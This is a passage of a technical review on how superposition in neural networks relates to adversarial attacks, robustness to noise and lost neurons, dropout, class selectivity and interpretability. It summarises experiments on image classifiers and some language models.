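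To illustrate such an attack, suppose the pentagon's five directions stand for five classes, and an input has 0.6 of evidence for class 1 and 0.4 for class 2. Without a ReLU or biases, the network gives class 1 a score of 0.72 and class 2 a score of 0.59, so it correctly picks class 1. The attacker then adds 0.2 of evidence for class 3. Class 3's direction points partly towards class 2's and away from class 1's, so the score for class 2 rises to 0.65 and the score for class 1 falls to 0.56. The network now picks class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence and the attacker hasn't changed the evidence for either class.

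Stevinson and colleagues prove that the best way to move a network without nonlinear steps from class *j* to class *k* is to change each input in proportion to

v · (w_k − w_j),

where *v* is the direction that the input activates, and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. For a switch from class 1 to class 2 in the pentagon, this gives −0.69 for class 1 and 0.69 for class 2, but 1.12 for class 3 and −1.12 for class 5. The best attack therefore makes its largest changes to classes that seem irrelevant to the choice. This may be why adversarial changes to images look like noise to people.

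Attacks found by a standard search method pointed in nearly the direction given by the formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). This is weak evidence for the role of superposition, because the formula is just the slope of the difference between two scores, and gradient attacks follow slopes. Experiments that changed the overlaps give stronger evidence. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network put the classes at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any strength tested. With a fixed number of dimensions, accuracy under attack fell steadily as the number of classes grew. When the researchers forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks on the other classes did not change its inputs.

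The complete absence of successful attacks is partly due to the task. In this task, without overlaps, a class's score depends only on its own evidence, so an attacker can change the network's answer only by changing the correct answer too. But with photographs, an attacker may be able to activate a "dog" neuron by changing pixels in a way no person would notice, even if no other feature uses that neuron.

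Overlaps could also explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another. If one network's arrangement of features is a rotated copy of another's, the overlaps are the same and so is the best attack. Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar the arrangements were by changing the correlations in the data. When the inputs were independent, networks that started training from different random weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes tended to occur in pairs, 33% transferred. When each class tended to occur with its neighbours in a fixed circular order, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% of attacks transferred.

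They then inserted a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, which are transformer-based image classifiers. They measured how far each successful attack pushed the image towards every class and compared this with what the overlaps between classes predicted. They left out the original and target classes because including them would have inflated the match. For example, an attack that made the model mistake a truck for a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

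On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100. High correlations are partly unavoidable in the narrowest layers, because when all ten scores depend on the same two numbers, changing one score also changes most of the others in a fixed pattern. The correlations describe the form that attacks take in a packed classifier, but don't show that packing makes attacks easier.

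Ordinary classifiers may have similar overlaps without an added narrow layer. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, tends to make networks use fewer directions. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay in a model with 384 dimensions, the number of directions that accounted for 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but may not be necessary. Attacks exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input. They expect superposition to matter most in networks with limited capacity.

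### What adversarial training removes

If overlaps help attackers, training a network against attacks should reduce superposition. Elhage and colleagues tested this briefly and found that it did, but eliminating superposition completely required large attacks, 80% as large as the input itself. They suggested that stronger attack methods might work better.

Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs, with attacks of 10%. These networks had fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained on equally sparse data. In the pair they examined closely, the average interference between features was about half as large in the network trained on attacks. The networks trained on attacks still arranged their features in geometric patterns similar to those in ordinary networks, and they were often more robust than their remaining superposition would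 suggest.

To find out which features disappear, Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave the same model 30 strong features, with values multiplied by 6.0, and 70 weak ones, with values multiplied by 0.2. The weak features stand in for the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, which predict the label but flip under small changes. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two sparsest levels.

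The values 6.0 and 0.2 largely determined which features the network dropped. At the sparsest level, a weak feature has a strength of about 0.19 when it is present, and a strong one about 5.7. The attack could be up to a tenth as long as the average input, or about 0.9. That is almost five times the strength of a weak feature, enough to create or erase it, but only about a sixth of the strength of a strong one. Dropping the weak features also added little error, because all 70 together make up only about 0.3% of the squared signal that the network has to reproduce.

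At the two sparsest levels, ordinary training kept the weak features that adversarial training dropped. The choice of strengths did not guarantee this difference, so it is real evidence that adversarial training causes features to disappear. But Elimadi counts a feature as kept if its direction has a length of at least 0.01, while a fully represented feature has a length of about 1, so the ordinary networks may have represented some of the weak features only faintly. Elimadi also says that the models can be sensitive to the ratio between the two strengths. Repeating the experiment with smaller ratios would show how weak a feature has to be before adversarial training drops it.

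In an earlier experiment in the same paper, all 100 features had the same strength, but adversarial training still dropped more of them than ordinary training did. The dropped features seemed to have more harmful overlaps than the ones that remained. This difference is harder to interpret, because a dropped feature's vector has almost no length, so its direction is nearly random and its overlaps mean little.

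### Evidence from image classifiers

In a real classifier, researchers have to estimate superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis took versions of ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, that other researchers had trained against attacks of different sizes. They trained sparse autoencoders on each version, allowing 8, 16 or 32 active entries. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

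Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since an autoencoder should reconstruct activity better when there are fewer features to find and less interference. They could not think of another explanation, but the activity of robust networks may vary in fewer directions overall, which would make it easier to reconstruct regardless of how the features overlap. The tests by Korznikov and colleagues also showed that good reconstruction is a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has found the true features.

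Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder entries were active on attacked images. In the last group of layers, the average was 126 for ordinary images, 128 after a weaker, single-step attack and 351 after a strong, many-step attack, so not every disturbance causes a large increase. The increase after the strong attack fits the idea that strong attacks change many features at once. But it could also be a result of the attack succeeding rather than part of how the attack works, because an image that looks like two classes at once may activate the features of both.

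Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, came to a different conclusion about adversarial training. They too train an autoencoder on a layer, but they look at how its activity is distributed. If pᵢ is the share of the total activity that comes from entry *i*, they calculate

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

F = exp(H(p)).

H is the entropy of the shares, and F is the effective number of features. Four entries with equal shares give F = 4. If one entry has 70% of the activity and the other three have 10% each, F is only about 2.6, because the weaker entries count for less. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, N. With two neurons, it would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. In toy models, where the researchers could also calculate superposition from the weights, this measure and the weight-based one had a correlation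 of 0.94.

They then adversarially trained small networks and ResNet-18 to recognise handwritten digits, clothing and the photographs in CIFAR-10, using attacks of increasing strength. When a network only had to distinguish two categories, this training increased F, in some cases doubling it. With ten categories, F fell by up to 60%. Wide networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them.

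For each network, Bereska and colleagues fitted a straight line to show how F, relative to its value without adversarial training, changes with the attack strength used in training. A slope of 1 means raising the attack strength by 0.1 adds 10% of the original number of features. A negative slope means adversarial training removes features. They then asked how the slope depends on the task and the network.

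| Change in the task or network | Effect on the slope |
|---|---|
| One step up in the number of categories (2, 3, 5, 10) | −0.745 ± 0.122 |
| One unit more of log width, single-layer networks | +0.220 ± 0.037 |
| One unit more of log width, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | +31.0 ± 2.0 |

Going from two categories to ten therefore lowers the slope by about 2.2, while making ResNet-18 eight times as wide raises it by about 65. The 65 figure comes from only four widths, and it is so much larger than the others that the sizes are hard to compare across experiments, though the directions are clearer. At full width, the early layers of ResNet-18 lost up to half of their features, while the late layers ended up with up to four times as many as before.

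Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it withstand attacks, while a network without spare capacity has to give up some features. Some results don't fit this account. In tasks with three categories, for example, weak attacks during training increased F and strong ones reduced it below its original value, and the researchers don't know why.

The two groups measured different things, so their results are hard to compare. Gorton and Lewis used the lengths of known feature directions in the toy networks and reconstruction error in ResNet-18, while F depends on how evenly the activity is spread over the entries. If rarely used entries became more active, F could rise without any new features, and the same network could also become easier to reconstruct. F also varies with the autoencoder's settings, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using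 it only to compare networks measured in the same way. The attack formula depends on how much the features overlap, which neither reconstruction error nor F measures directly.

The tasks also differed. Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18 models trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, which is much harder than sorting them into the ten categories of CIFAR-10. According to Bereska and colleagues, adversarial training should remove features when the task is hard, so both groups may be right.

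If a network becomes more robust while F/N rises, then reducing superposition can't be the only way to withstand attacks. But superposition might still make the network easier to attack, since other changes could have made it more robust despite the extra crowding. To settle this, someone would have to reduce superposition in a real network without adversarial training and then attack it. Bereska and colleagues propose doing so with softmax linear units, the activation function that makes neurons compete. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) finds that features in language models are easier to change one at a time when they are closer to right angles, and raises the question of whether enforcing such angles would also reduce vulnerability to attack.

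### Narrow networks

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained and tested more than 1,200 image classifiers for *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. Among classifiers that needed the same amount of computation, deep, narrow ones were more robust than shallow, wide ones, and the best ratio of depth to width was 7:3. This result is an objection to the superposition account, because deep, narrow networks should be easier to attack if narrow layers pack features more tightly and packing helps attackers.

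In a 2023 online discussion of this argument, Davies questioned its first step. If two networks learn the same features and have the same number of neurons, Davies saw no reason to expect more superposition in the narrower one. The reply was that each layer has to carry a certain amount of information about the input, so a narrower layer must carry more per neuron.

Which side is right depends on how the network spreads its features across layers. Narrow layers are more crowded if every layer has to represent all the features, but each layer may need to hold fewer if a deep network can compute some features early, use them and then discard them. Huang and colleagues didn't measure superposition, so we can't tell from their results which of these happens. They also used adversarial training for all their networks, which seems to change the number of features by itself. The objection is a good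 reason not to use width as a measure of crowding, but it isn't strong evidence against the attack mechanism.

Other studies of width also have mixed results. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) divided classifiers into three stages and narrowed one stage at a time. Narrowing either of the first two made the networks less robust, while moderately narrowing the last made them more robust. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) notes that wider networks usually get more answers right under attack, but finds that they respond less well to the part of training meant to keep their predictions stable. Part of their advantage may come from being more accurate even without an attack. As with readability, wider networks may represent more features instead of giving each one more room.

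### Networks that rely on a few neurons

A network can also be easy to attack because some of its weights are too large. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which a few neurons or directions dominate each layer. It calls these networks compressible because engineers can delete the rest of each layer with little loss of performance.

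Suppose a layer can stretch its input along 100 separate directions, and the squares of the stretching factors add up to 100. If the layer stretches all directions equally, each factor is 1. If it uses only four directions, and stretches them equally, each of those four factors is 5. An attacker who changes the input by 0.1 along one of the four then changes the layer's output by 0.5 instead of 0.1, and later layers may amplify this change.

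In their simplest experiments, Barsbey and colleagues kept the overall size of the weights fixed and used training penalties to make networks more compressible. The more compressible a network became, the lower its accuracy under attack. In a network trained on handwritten digits, attacks also lined up more closely with the dominant directions, as the theory predicts. The same pattern appeared in larger image classifiers, including vision transformers. Adversarial training made all the networks more robust, but the compressible ones were still less robust than the others.

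Compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal attacks, in which a single change fools the network on many images. Making all the weights larger without concentrating them made networks easier to attack one image at a time, but not more vulnerable to universal attacks. This suggests that concentrating the weights makes networks vulnerable to changes in the same directions for every image.

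Stevinson and colleagues think this fits their account, because class directions have to overlap if a layer uses only a few dimensions. They add that the overlaps determine which attacks work, and that two layers with the same number of dimensions can have quite different overlaps. But the stretching mechanism doesn't need overlap. A network with a separate neuron for every feature could still be easy to attack if a few neurons had much larger weights than the others.

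The case for sparse networks depends on the kind of sparsity. A network dominated by a few neurons behaves like a small network, however wide it is. The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues have wide layers with scattered connections, an arrangement that the main results of Barsbey and colleagues don't cover. The closest evidence Barsbey and colleagues cite comes from Feng and colleagues, who found that moderate sparsity could make networks more robust but excessive sparsity made them vulnerable again.

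## Redundancy against noise and lost neurons

Besides deliberate attacks, networks have to cope with random damage, such as noisy activations or neurons that stop working. How well they cope depends on how many neurons carry each feature. A network with one neuron per feature should do badly, because no other neuron carries the same feature.

### The value of spare copies

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, each representing a different feature, and each neuron independently has a 20% chance of failing. Each feature then has a 20% chance of disappearing. If each feature instead has four neurons of its own, it disappears only when all four fail, which has a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. However, the 100 neurons then represent only 25 features.

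| Copies of each feature | Features in the layer | Chance of losing a given feature | Average number of surviving features | Chance that all survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 80 | almost 0% |
| 2 | 50 | 4% | 48 | 13% |
| 4 | 25 | 0.16% | 24.96 | 96% |

The layer without copies still keeps the most features on average. Its weakness is that nobody can count on any particular feature surviving.

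Averaging copies of a neuron also reduces noise. If each neuron's activation has an independent random error of typical size σ, the average of *r* copies has an error of typical size σ/√r, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. Four copies halve the error, and 100 copies cut it to a tenth.

The same arithmetic applies when dropout switches off neurons at random during training. According to *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (2014), dropout adds an average squared error to an autoencoder's output of

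p(1 − p) Σ (hᵢ‖wᵢ‖)²,

where *p* is the dropout rate, hᵢ is a neuron's activation and ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of its output weights. If one neuron supplies a signal of 1 and *p* is 0.2, the squared error is 0.16, so the typical error is 0.4. If four neurons each supply a quarter of the signal, the squared error is 0.04 and the typical error is 0.2. Dropout therefore gives training a reason to spread each feature over several neurons.

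But averaging only helps to the extent that the errors are independent. If four dog neurons with identical input weights receive the same blurry photograph, their errors will be identical. Even if the correlation between errors were only 0.5, averaging an unlimited number of copies would reduce the typical error by just 29%. So spare copies protect well against damage inside a network, but much less well against damage to its inputs.

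### Redundancy is not superposition

Redundancy means spreading one feature over many neurons, while superposition means fitting many features into fewer dimensions. They are easy to confuse because both spread information across neurons and can make a neuron respond to several features. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) names superposition as the suspected cause of polysemantic neurons and explains that redundancy also discourages monosemantic ones.

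Interference is unavoidable only with superposition. Suppose four neurons represent two features, with directions A = (½, ½, ½, ½) and B = (½, ½, −½, −½). Every neuron responds to both features, so all four look polysemantic. But the directions are at right angles, so each feature's readout is exact whether or not the other is present.

If one neuron fails while only A is present, A's readout falls from 1 to 0.75 and B's shifts from 0 to either 0.25 or -0.25. If each feature instead had two neurons to itself, losing one of A's would halve A's readout but leave B's at 0. Mixing the features therefore reduces the damage to A's readout, but it causes an error in B's and makes the neurons harder to label.

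### What dropout does to a code

Copying uses more neurons than necessary to protect against failure. Storing two features so that they survive the loss of any one neuron takes four neurons with copying, but only three if the neurons store *a*, *b* and *a + b*, because any two of these values determine the third. The *a + b* neuron responds to both features, so a network with few neurons to spare may end up with polysemantic neurons, even though redundancy doesn't require them.

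Marshall and Kirchner calculate how much capacity redundancy can preserve under dropout. If a layer can carry an amount of information C and dropout removes a fraction D of its neurons, a code without redundancy loses information at every layer and has C(1 − D)ᴺ left after N layers, while an ideal error-correcting code keeps C(1 − D) throughout. With 20% dropout and five layers, that is 33% of the original capacity without redundancy and 80% with the ideal code. Keeping four copies of every feature would leave only 25% of the capacity for different features.

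They infer that dropout makes neurons less monosemantic from measurements of redundancy, not from a count of how many concepts each neuron responded to. They trained image autoencoders with different amounts of dropout and found that higher dropout concentrated the variation in each layer's activity into fewer directions. In a separate test, a very deep network trained with dropout learned to preserve information about its input instead of losing more at every layer.

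They also found a hint that spread-out activity can be interpretable. They had GPT-4 describe random mixtures of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and tested how well the descriptions predicted the mixtures' activity. Descriptions of mixtures predicted activity best in the layers where descriptions of single neurons predicted it worst.

Bereska and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. They trained small networks, with 16 to 128 neurons, on three tasks that each involved determining whether the number of ones among four binary digits was odd or even. As they raised dropout from 0 to 90%, the effective number of features fell steadily, by up to half, with the sharpest drop in narrow networks. If polysemantic neurons always meant more superposition, dropout should have increased the effective number of features.

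The four-neuron layer shows how both findings can be true. Suppose it starts with one feature per neuron, so it has four effective features and every neuron is monosemantic. Under dropout, training drops two of the features and spreads the other two over all four neurons, as with A and B. The layer is now less crowded, with only two effective features, but its neurons are more polysemantic because each one responds to both features.

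Bereska and colleagues suggest this kind of explanation, in which redundant features crowd out less important ones, but they describe the experiment as exploratory. Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so some features may have disappeared because the networks were getting worse at the puzzles. Telling the two explanations apart would require measuring redundancy and the number of features in the same networks.

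### Removing neurons from trained networks

The most direct test of fragility is to remove neurons from a finished network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this with three image classifiers, ranging from a small network for handwritten digits to a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They removed more and more neurons in random order by setting their activations to zero. (In image networks of this kind, a "neuron" here means a whole feature map, which looks for one pattern across the image.)

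Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on correct labels and others on partly or entirely random labels, which a network can only memorise. The memorising networks lost accuracy much faster as the researchers removed neurons or added random noise to every neuron. The researchers expected this because memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random loss is more likely to remove a neuron the network relies on.

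The pattern also appeared without random labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same photographs, the five most accurate on new images withstood the loss of neurons better than the five least accurate. In another set of 192 networks with varied training settings, the correlation between robustness to lost neurons and accuracy on new images was 0.91.

Digit classifiers trained with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout lost little accuracy when researchers removed up to about that share of their neurons. When more were removed, networks that had memorised random labels quickly got worse, while networks trained on correct labels stayed robust. This would make sense if training produces only as many spare copies of information as the dropout rate requires. In that case, the robustness of the networks trained on correct labels must come mostly from something other than these copies.

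Morcos and colleagues also asked whether neurons that specialise in one class matter more. They measured a neuron's class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. If selective neurons had no backup, removing them should be especially harmful. But selectivity had almost no correlation with importance in the digit classifier (0.10), and a negative one (−0.43) in a classifier for the CIFAR-10 photographs, mainly because of its early layers.

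This result made researchers more sceptical about studying selective neurons, but it is weak evidence against monosemantic ones. A neuron that responds only to pointed ears would be active for cats, foxes and many dogs, so it would have low class selectivity despite having one clear meaning. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test selectivity for features. It is also hard to interpret the result when removing a single selective neuron has little effect, because the neuron could be useless or have a backup.

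More recently, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) removed neurons from GPT-2 and tested how well it could still tell apart the two meanings of words such as "bank". Removing neurons that respond to only one of the meanings lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points, from an average of 73%. Removing neurons that respond equally to both lowered it by less than one point. Selective neurons matter for this task, but the task tests the same distinction used to select them. Morcos and colleagues, by contrast, measured the effect on a classifier's overall loss, which removing a neuron for one class may barely change.

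Some neurons in language models have backups. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) studied a group of six neurons involved in pairing "an" with a vowel. It tested all 64 on/off combinations of the six, with nearly all the other feedforward neurons in the same six layers switched off. Removing any one of the six, even the strongest, left the predictions almost identical to the full model's. Other groups had different amounts of redundancy, so this one may not be typical.

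*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) found small sets of neurons whose removal makes a language model's performance collapse. In the two Llama models where the researchers tested smaller subsets of these neurons, removing any single subset was not enough to cause a collapse. The neurons may be redundant, as in the copying example, where a feature disappears only when the last copy fails. The damage may also add up as more neurons are removed, until the model stops working.

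The damage from removing a neuron also depends on what replaces its activation. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing neurons at their average activation did more harm than setting them to zero. According to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), both methods can put a model into states that never occur naturally. The paper mainly uses a third method, which gives the neuron the activation it would have on a different input. This caused the largest drop in accuracy, as one would expect, since it adds misleading information as well as removing the right information. The score on any of these tests is therefore not a simple measure of how well a network would survive a failed neuron.

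### Corrupted images and class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, changed selectivity during training instead of removing neurons afterwards. They added the network's average class selectivity to the training objective, so that they could reward or penalise it:

loss = ordinary loss − α × average selectivity

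A negative α makes neurons less selective, and a positive one makes them more selective. The networks were then tested on images with natural corruptions, such as changes in brightness or contrast, and on adversarial images.

For a classifier with 200 image categories, penalising selectivity raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%, and it helped with all 15 types of corruption. Rewarding selectivity either had no effect or lowered accuracy. Against adversarial attacks, however, the more selective networks did better once the attacks were strong enough to outweigh differences in ordinary accuracy.

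A training method that improves robustness to corruptions also made neurons less selective, while adversarial training made them more selective. Leavitt and Morcos found the same difference in two other classifiers, but they hesitate to generalize beyond image classifiers of this type.

The study suggests that neurons in less selective networks respond more consistently to changes in the input, which gives an attacker more to exploit. Under natural corruption, spreading class information over many neurons may reduce the damage, but only if the neurons respond to different aspects of the image, because exact copies would make the same errors. The study therefore doesn't show whether selective networks are more fragile when neurons fail.

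It also doesn't show that superposition protects against corruption, because a neuron with low class selectivity can still have one clear meaning.

### Evidence that more readable features are more robust

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Interpretability* that monosemantic features improve robustness. They started with an image model trained without labels to produce similar activations for altered copies of the same photograph. They made its features more monosemantic either by training the model so that its final activations couldn't be negative or by adding a sparse autoencoder afterwards. They then trained a simple classifier on each set of features. The table shows each classifier's accuracy, in percent, on 100 categories of photographs.

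| Test | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative features |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 66.8 | 66.1 | 66.8 |
| 30% of training labels wrong | 60.1 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| 90% of training labels wrong | 34.5 | 45.7 | 48.1 |
| Strong random noise in test images | 28.9 | 30.7 | 33.3 |
| Corrupted test images | 31.7 | 32.5 | 33.6 |
| Sketches instead of photographs | 23.5 | 24.4 | 25.2 |

The largest gains came when most of the labels were wrong. A classifier can still learn from such data because the right label remains about 11 times as common as any particular wrong one. The gains on corrupted images and sketches were only one or two points.

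"Monosemantic" is a relative term here. For each unit, Zhang and colleagues took the images that activated it and measured the share belonging to the most common class. This was 1.0% for ordinary features, 7.2% for the sparse autoencoder and 12.3% for the non-negative features. With 100 equally common classes, a unit active on every image would score 1%. Even among the non-negative features, nearly nine tenths of the images that activated a typical unit belonged to other classes, although some of them may have shared a property that the unit detects.

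They also fine-tuned the whole image model, adjusting it with labelled examples. With only a tenth of the usual training images, keeping activations non-negative raised accuracy on new images from 49.2% to 52.9%. With all the images, the gain was half a percentage point. The non-negative model was less accurate on its training images, which suggests that it was less prone to learning accidental details of the training data (overfitting).

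The language-model results were mixed. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so Zhang and colleagues compared a standard fine-tuning method with a version that makes the changes to the model's activations sparser. When they fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model to classify reviews, a score for harmful answers rose from 4.8 to 7.9 with the standard method and fell to 3.5 with the sparse version. When they fine-tuned it on general instructions, the scores were almost the same, at 6.1 and 6.0. They used sparsity as a stand-in for monosemanticity and didn't check whether the changes were easier to interpret.

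To explain the gains, they used a version of the toy model with 40 features and 20 dimensions, in which a classifier has to identify the largest feature. Without noise, features in superposition gave 58% accuracy and separate features gave 50%, because superposition preserves some information about more features. Separate features were more accurate when 90% of the labels were wrong (31% to 26%) and when the inputs were noisy (19% to 16%). Each feature was present 80% of the time, so features interfered unusually often.

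Their mathematical argument uses two features and one dimension. The separate code keeps x₁, the packed code keeps x₁ − x₂, and the label says which feature is larger. They measure how well a code separates the two labels by

J = (distance between the two averages) / (product of the two standard deviations).

They prove that J is higher for the packed code when labels are correct and higher for the separate code once at least a quarter of the labels are wrong.

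J depends on the scale of the activations, which weakens this proof. Doubling every activation doubles the distance but quadruples the product, so J halves even though the code contains the same information. The correlation between a code and the label doesn't depend on scale. Random label errors reduce it by the same factor for both codes, so the packed code keeps the higher correlation at every noise level below one half. Reduced overfitting is a more plausible explanation for the gains, since a classifier trained on limited examples may fit wrong labels less easily when few features are active on each image.

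These experiments show that fairly sparse features can help a classifier learn from bad labels or few examples. That could be true even if the features had no spare copies, and none of the experiments removed neurons or added noise to them.

The results on corrupted images conflict with those of Leavitt and Morcos, who found that less selective neurons helped. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues made the final features more selective when training the classifier on frozen features, while Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity throughout the network. Early layers detect features such as edges and textures, which appear in nearly every class, so rewarding early neurons for responding to a single class may make them worse at detecting these features. This fits the earlier finding by Morcos and colleagues that the negative link between selectivity and importance came mainly from early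 layers.

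## Whether adversarial training makes networks easier to interpret

The claim that interpretable representations are non-robust looks weakest when "robust" means hard to attack, because several groups since 2018 have reported that adversarial training makes image classifiers easier to interpret. But much of the evidence comes from researchers looking at pictures, and studies have used "easier to interpret" to mean different things.

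### What researchers saw in robust classifiers

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, mapped how sensitive a classifier's loss is to each pixel. The maps looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed edges and other visible parts of the image for adversarially trained ones. The researchers also made large changes to images to raise each network's loss. With an ordinary network, the resulting image looked like a noisy version of the original, while with an adversarially trained network it often looked like an object from another class.

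They judged all this by eye and call the experiments on pixel maps "only exploratory". A pixel map also describes the whole network's response to one image, so it doesn't show whether any single neuron has a clear meaning.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues studied the layer just before the output of ResNet-50. They adjusted the pixels of one photograph, for example of a dog, until the layer's activations nearly matched those for another, for example of a crab. The adjusted picture still looked like the dog when they used an ordinary network, but came to look like the crab when they used a robust one. The robust network also gave this result for kinds of object that weren't in its training data.

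They then studied single neurons by changing the pixels of a photograph or of random noise to make one neuron as active as possible. This mostly produced meaningless patterns in the ordinary network, but recognisable ones, such as stripes or red limbs, in the robust network. A neuron gave the same pattern from different starting pictures, and the pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the neuron most strongly.

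Engstrom and colleagues judged the pictures themselves, and they don't report ratings by other people or a count of recognisable neurons. They chose some neurons at random and others deliberately. They also looked mainly at strong activations, which can hide a neuron's other meanings.

The comparison may partly reflect how the visualisation method works. The method searches for an image that makes a neuron as active as possible, which is much like an adversarial attack. In an ordinary network, the search can find faint pixel patterns that strongly activate a neuron but look nothing like the photographs that normally activate it. The neuron might still respond to one recognisable thing in real photographs. Cammarata's team got more informative pictures from an ordinary network when they stopped pushing activations as high as possible. Adversarial training may therefore make neurons easier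 to visualise without making them respond to fewer things.

### Why networks use patterns that people don't see

Tsipras and colleagues give a mathematical example of why an ordinary network might rely on patterns that are easy to tamper with. Each input belongs to one of two classes. One strong feature matches the class 95% of the time. Many weak features each vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean that depends on the class. With 10,000 weak features, that mean might be 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other.

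A single weak feature says almost nothing about the class, but the average of all 10,000 varies by only about 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. A network trained only for accuracy will therefore use the weak features. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06, far less than its normal variation, reverses the average and makes the network wrong 99.9% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs has at most 19% accuracy under this attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

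This example does not depend on superposition. A network with a separate neuron for each of the 10,000 features would be just as easy to attack.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues looked for such patterns in real photographs. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the photographs in CIFAR-10.
2. Give each training image a new label, either at random or by moving every class on by one, so that all dogs become "frogs".
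3. Change each image slightly so that the classifier gives it the new label.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the changed images and new labels, then test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

The changes would alter each colour value by less than 1% of its range if they were spread evenly over an image. To a person, the training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The table shows the new network's percentage accuracy on ordinary test images. The second dataset is a version of ImageNet with nine broad categories.

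| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine-category ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Changed images with random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Changed images with every class moved on by one | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network that had learned the visible content of the images in the last row would label every dog in the test set a frog and score close to zero. The network trained on those images scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the tiny changes. These changes therefore contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary photographs.

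When the researchers repeated the experiment using a robust classifier to make the changes, accuracy fell to 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with shifted ones. In the shifted case, the new network had mostly learned to label dogs as "frog", as one would expect if the changes no longer contained useful hidden patterns.

They also tried to remove the hidden patterns from the training data. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until a robust network's last hidden layer responded to both the same way. The adjusted image kept the original's label, so the features the robust network uses still predicted the label, while other features mostly didn't. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with 85.4% accuracy on normal photographs and 48.2% under a weak attack. Under the same attack, a normally trained network's accuracy is 4.5% and an adversarially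 trained network's is 82.5%. So much, but not all, of the vulnerability comes from patterns in the data.

### One feature per neuron without a meaning

These results suggest that a person may not be able to read a code even if it has one unit per feature. If a network had a neuron for one of the hidden patterns, that neuron would respond only to that pattern, without interference from other features, and ablation would show which predictions depend on it. But someone looking at the images that activate the neuron might see nothing in common among them, or might notice an accidental similarity and mislabel the neuron.

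Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They also warn that visualisation methods designed to produce natural-looking pictures can hide what a network uses. On this view, making a network larger and sparser would separate its features but would not make all of them understandable.

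Their experiments don't show that real networks have neurons like this, because they tested training data and accuracy, not single neurons. Gorton and Lewis suggest instead that the small changes activate combinations of ordinary, useful features that interfere with one another. A seemingly meaningless pattern would then be a mixture of meaningful ones, and a network without superposition could separate it into readable parts. To learn from such mixtures, a new network would probably need features that overlap in similar ways to the first network's. Stevinson and colleagues showed that this can happen, at least in small networks.

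Both kinds of attack may exist. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Nakkiran constructed adversarial changes that don't transfer between networks, and that a classifier couldn't learn anything useful from them.

It is also unclear how unreadable the hidden patterns are. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction (2020)* suggests that people may miss them because human vision isn't sharp enough, or because the patterns are spread over the whole image. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels computers would give to adversarial images. They did well above chance on most of them, so people may be able to perceive some of what the computers respond to.

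### Two explanations for readable robust networks

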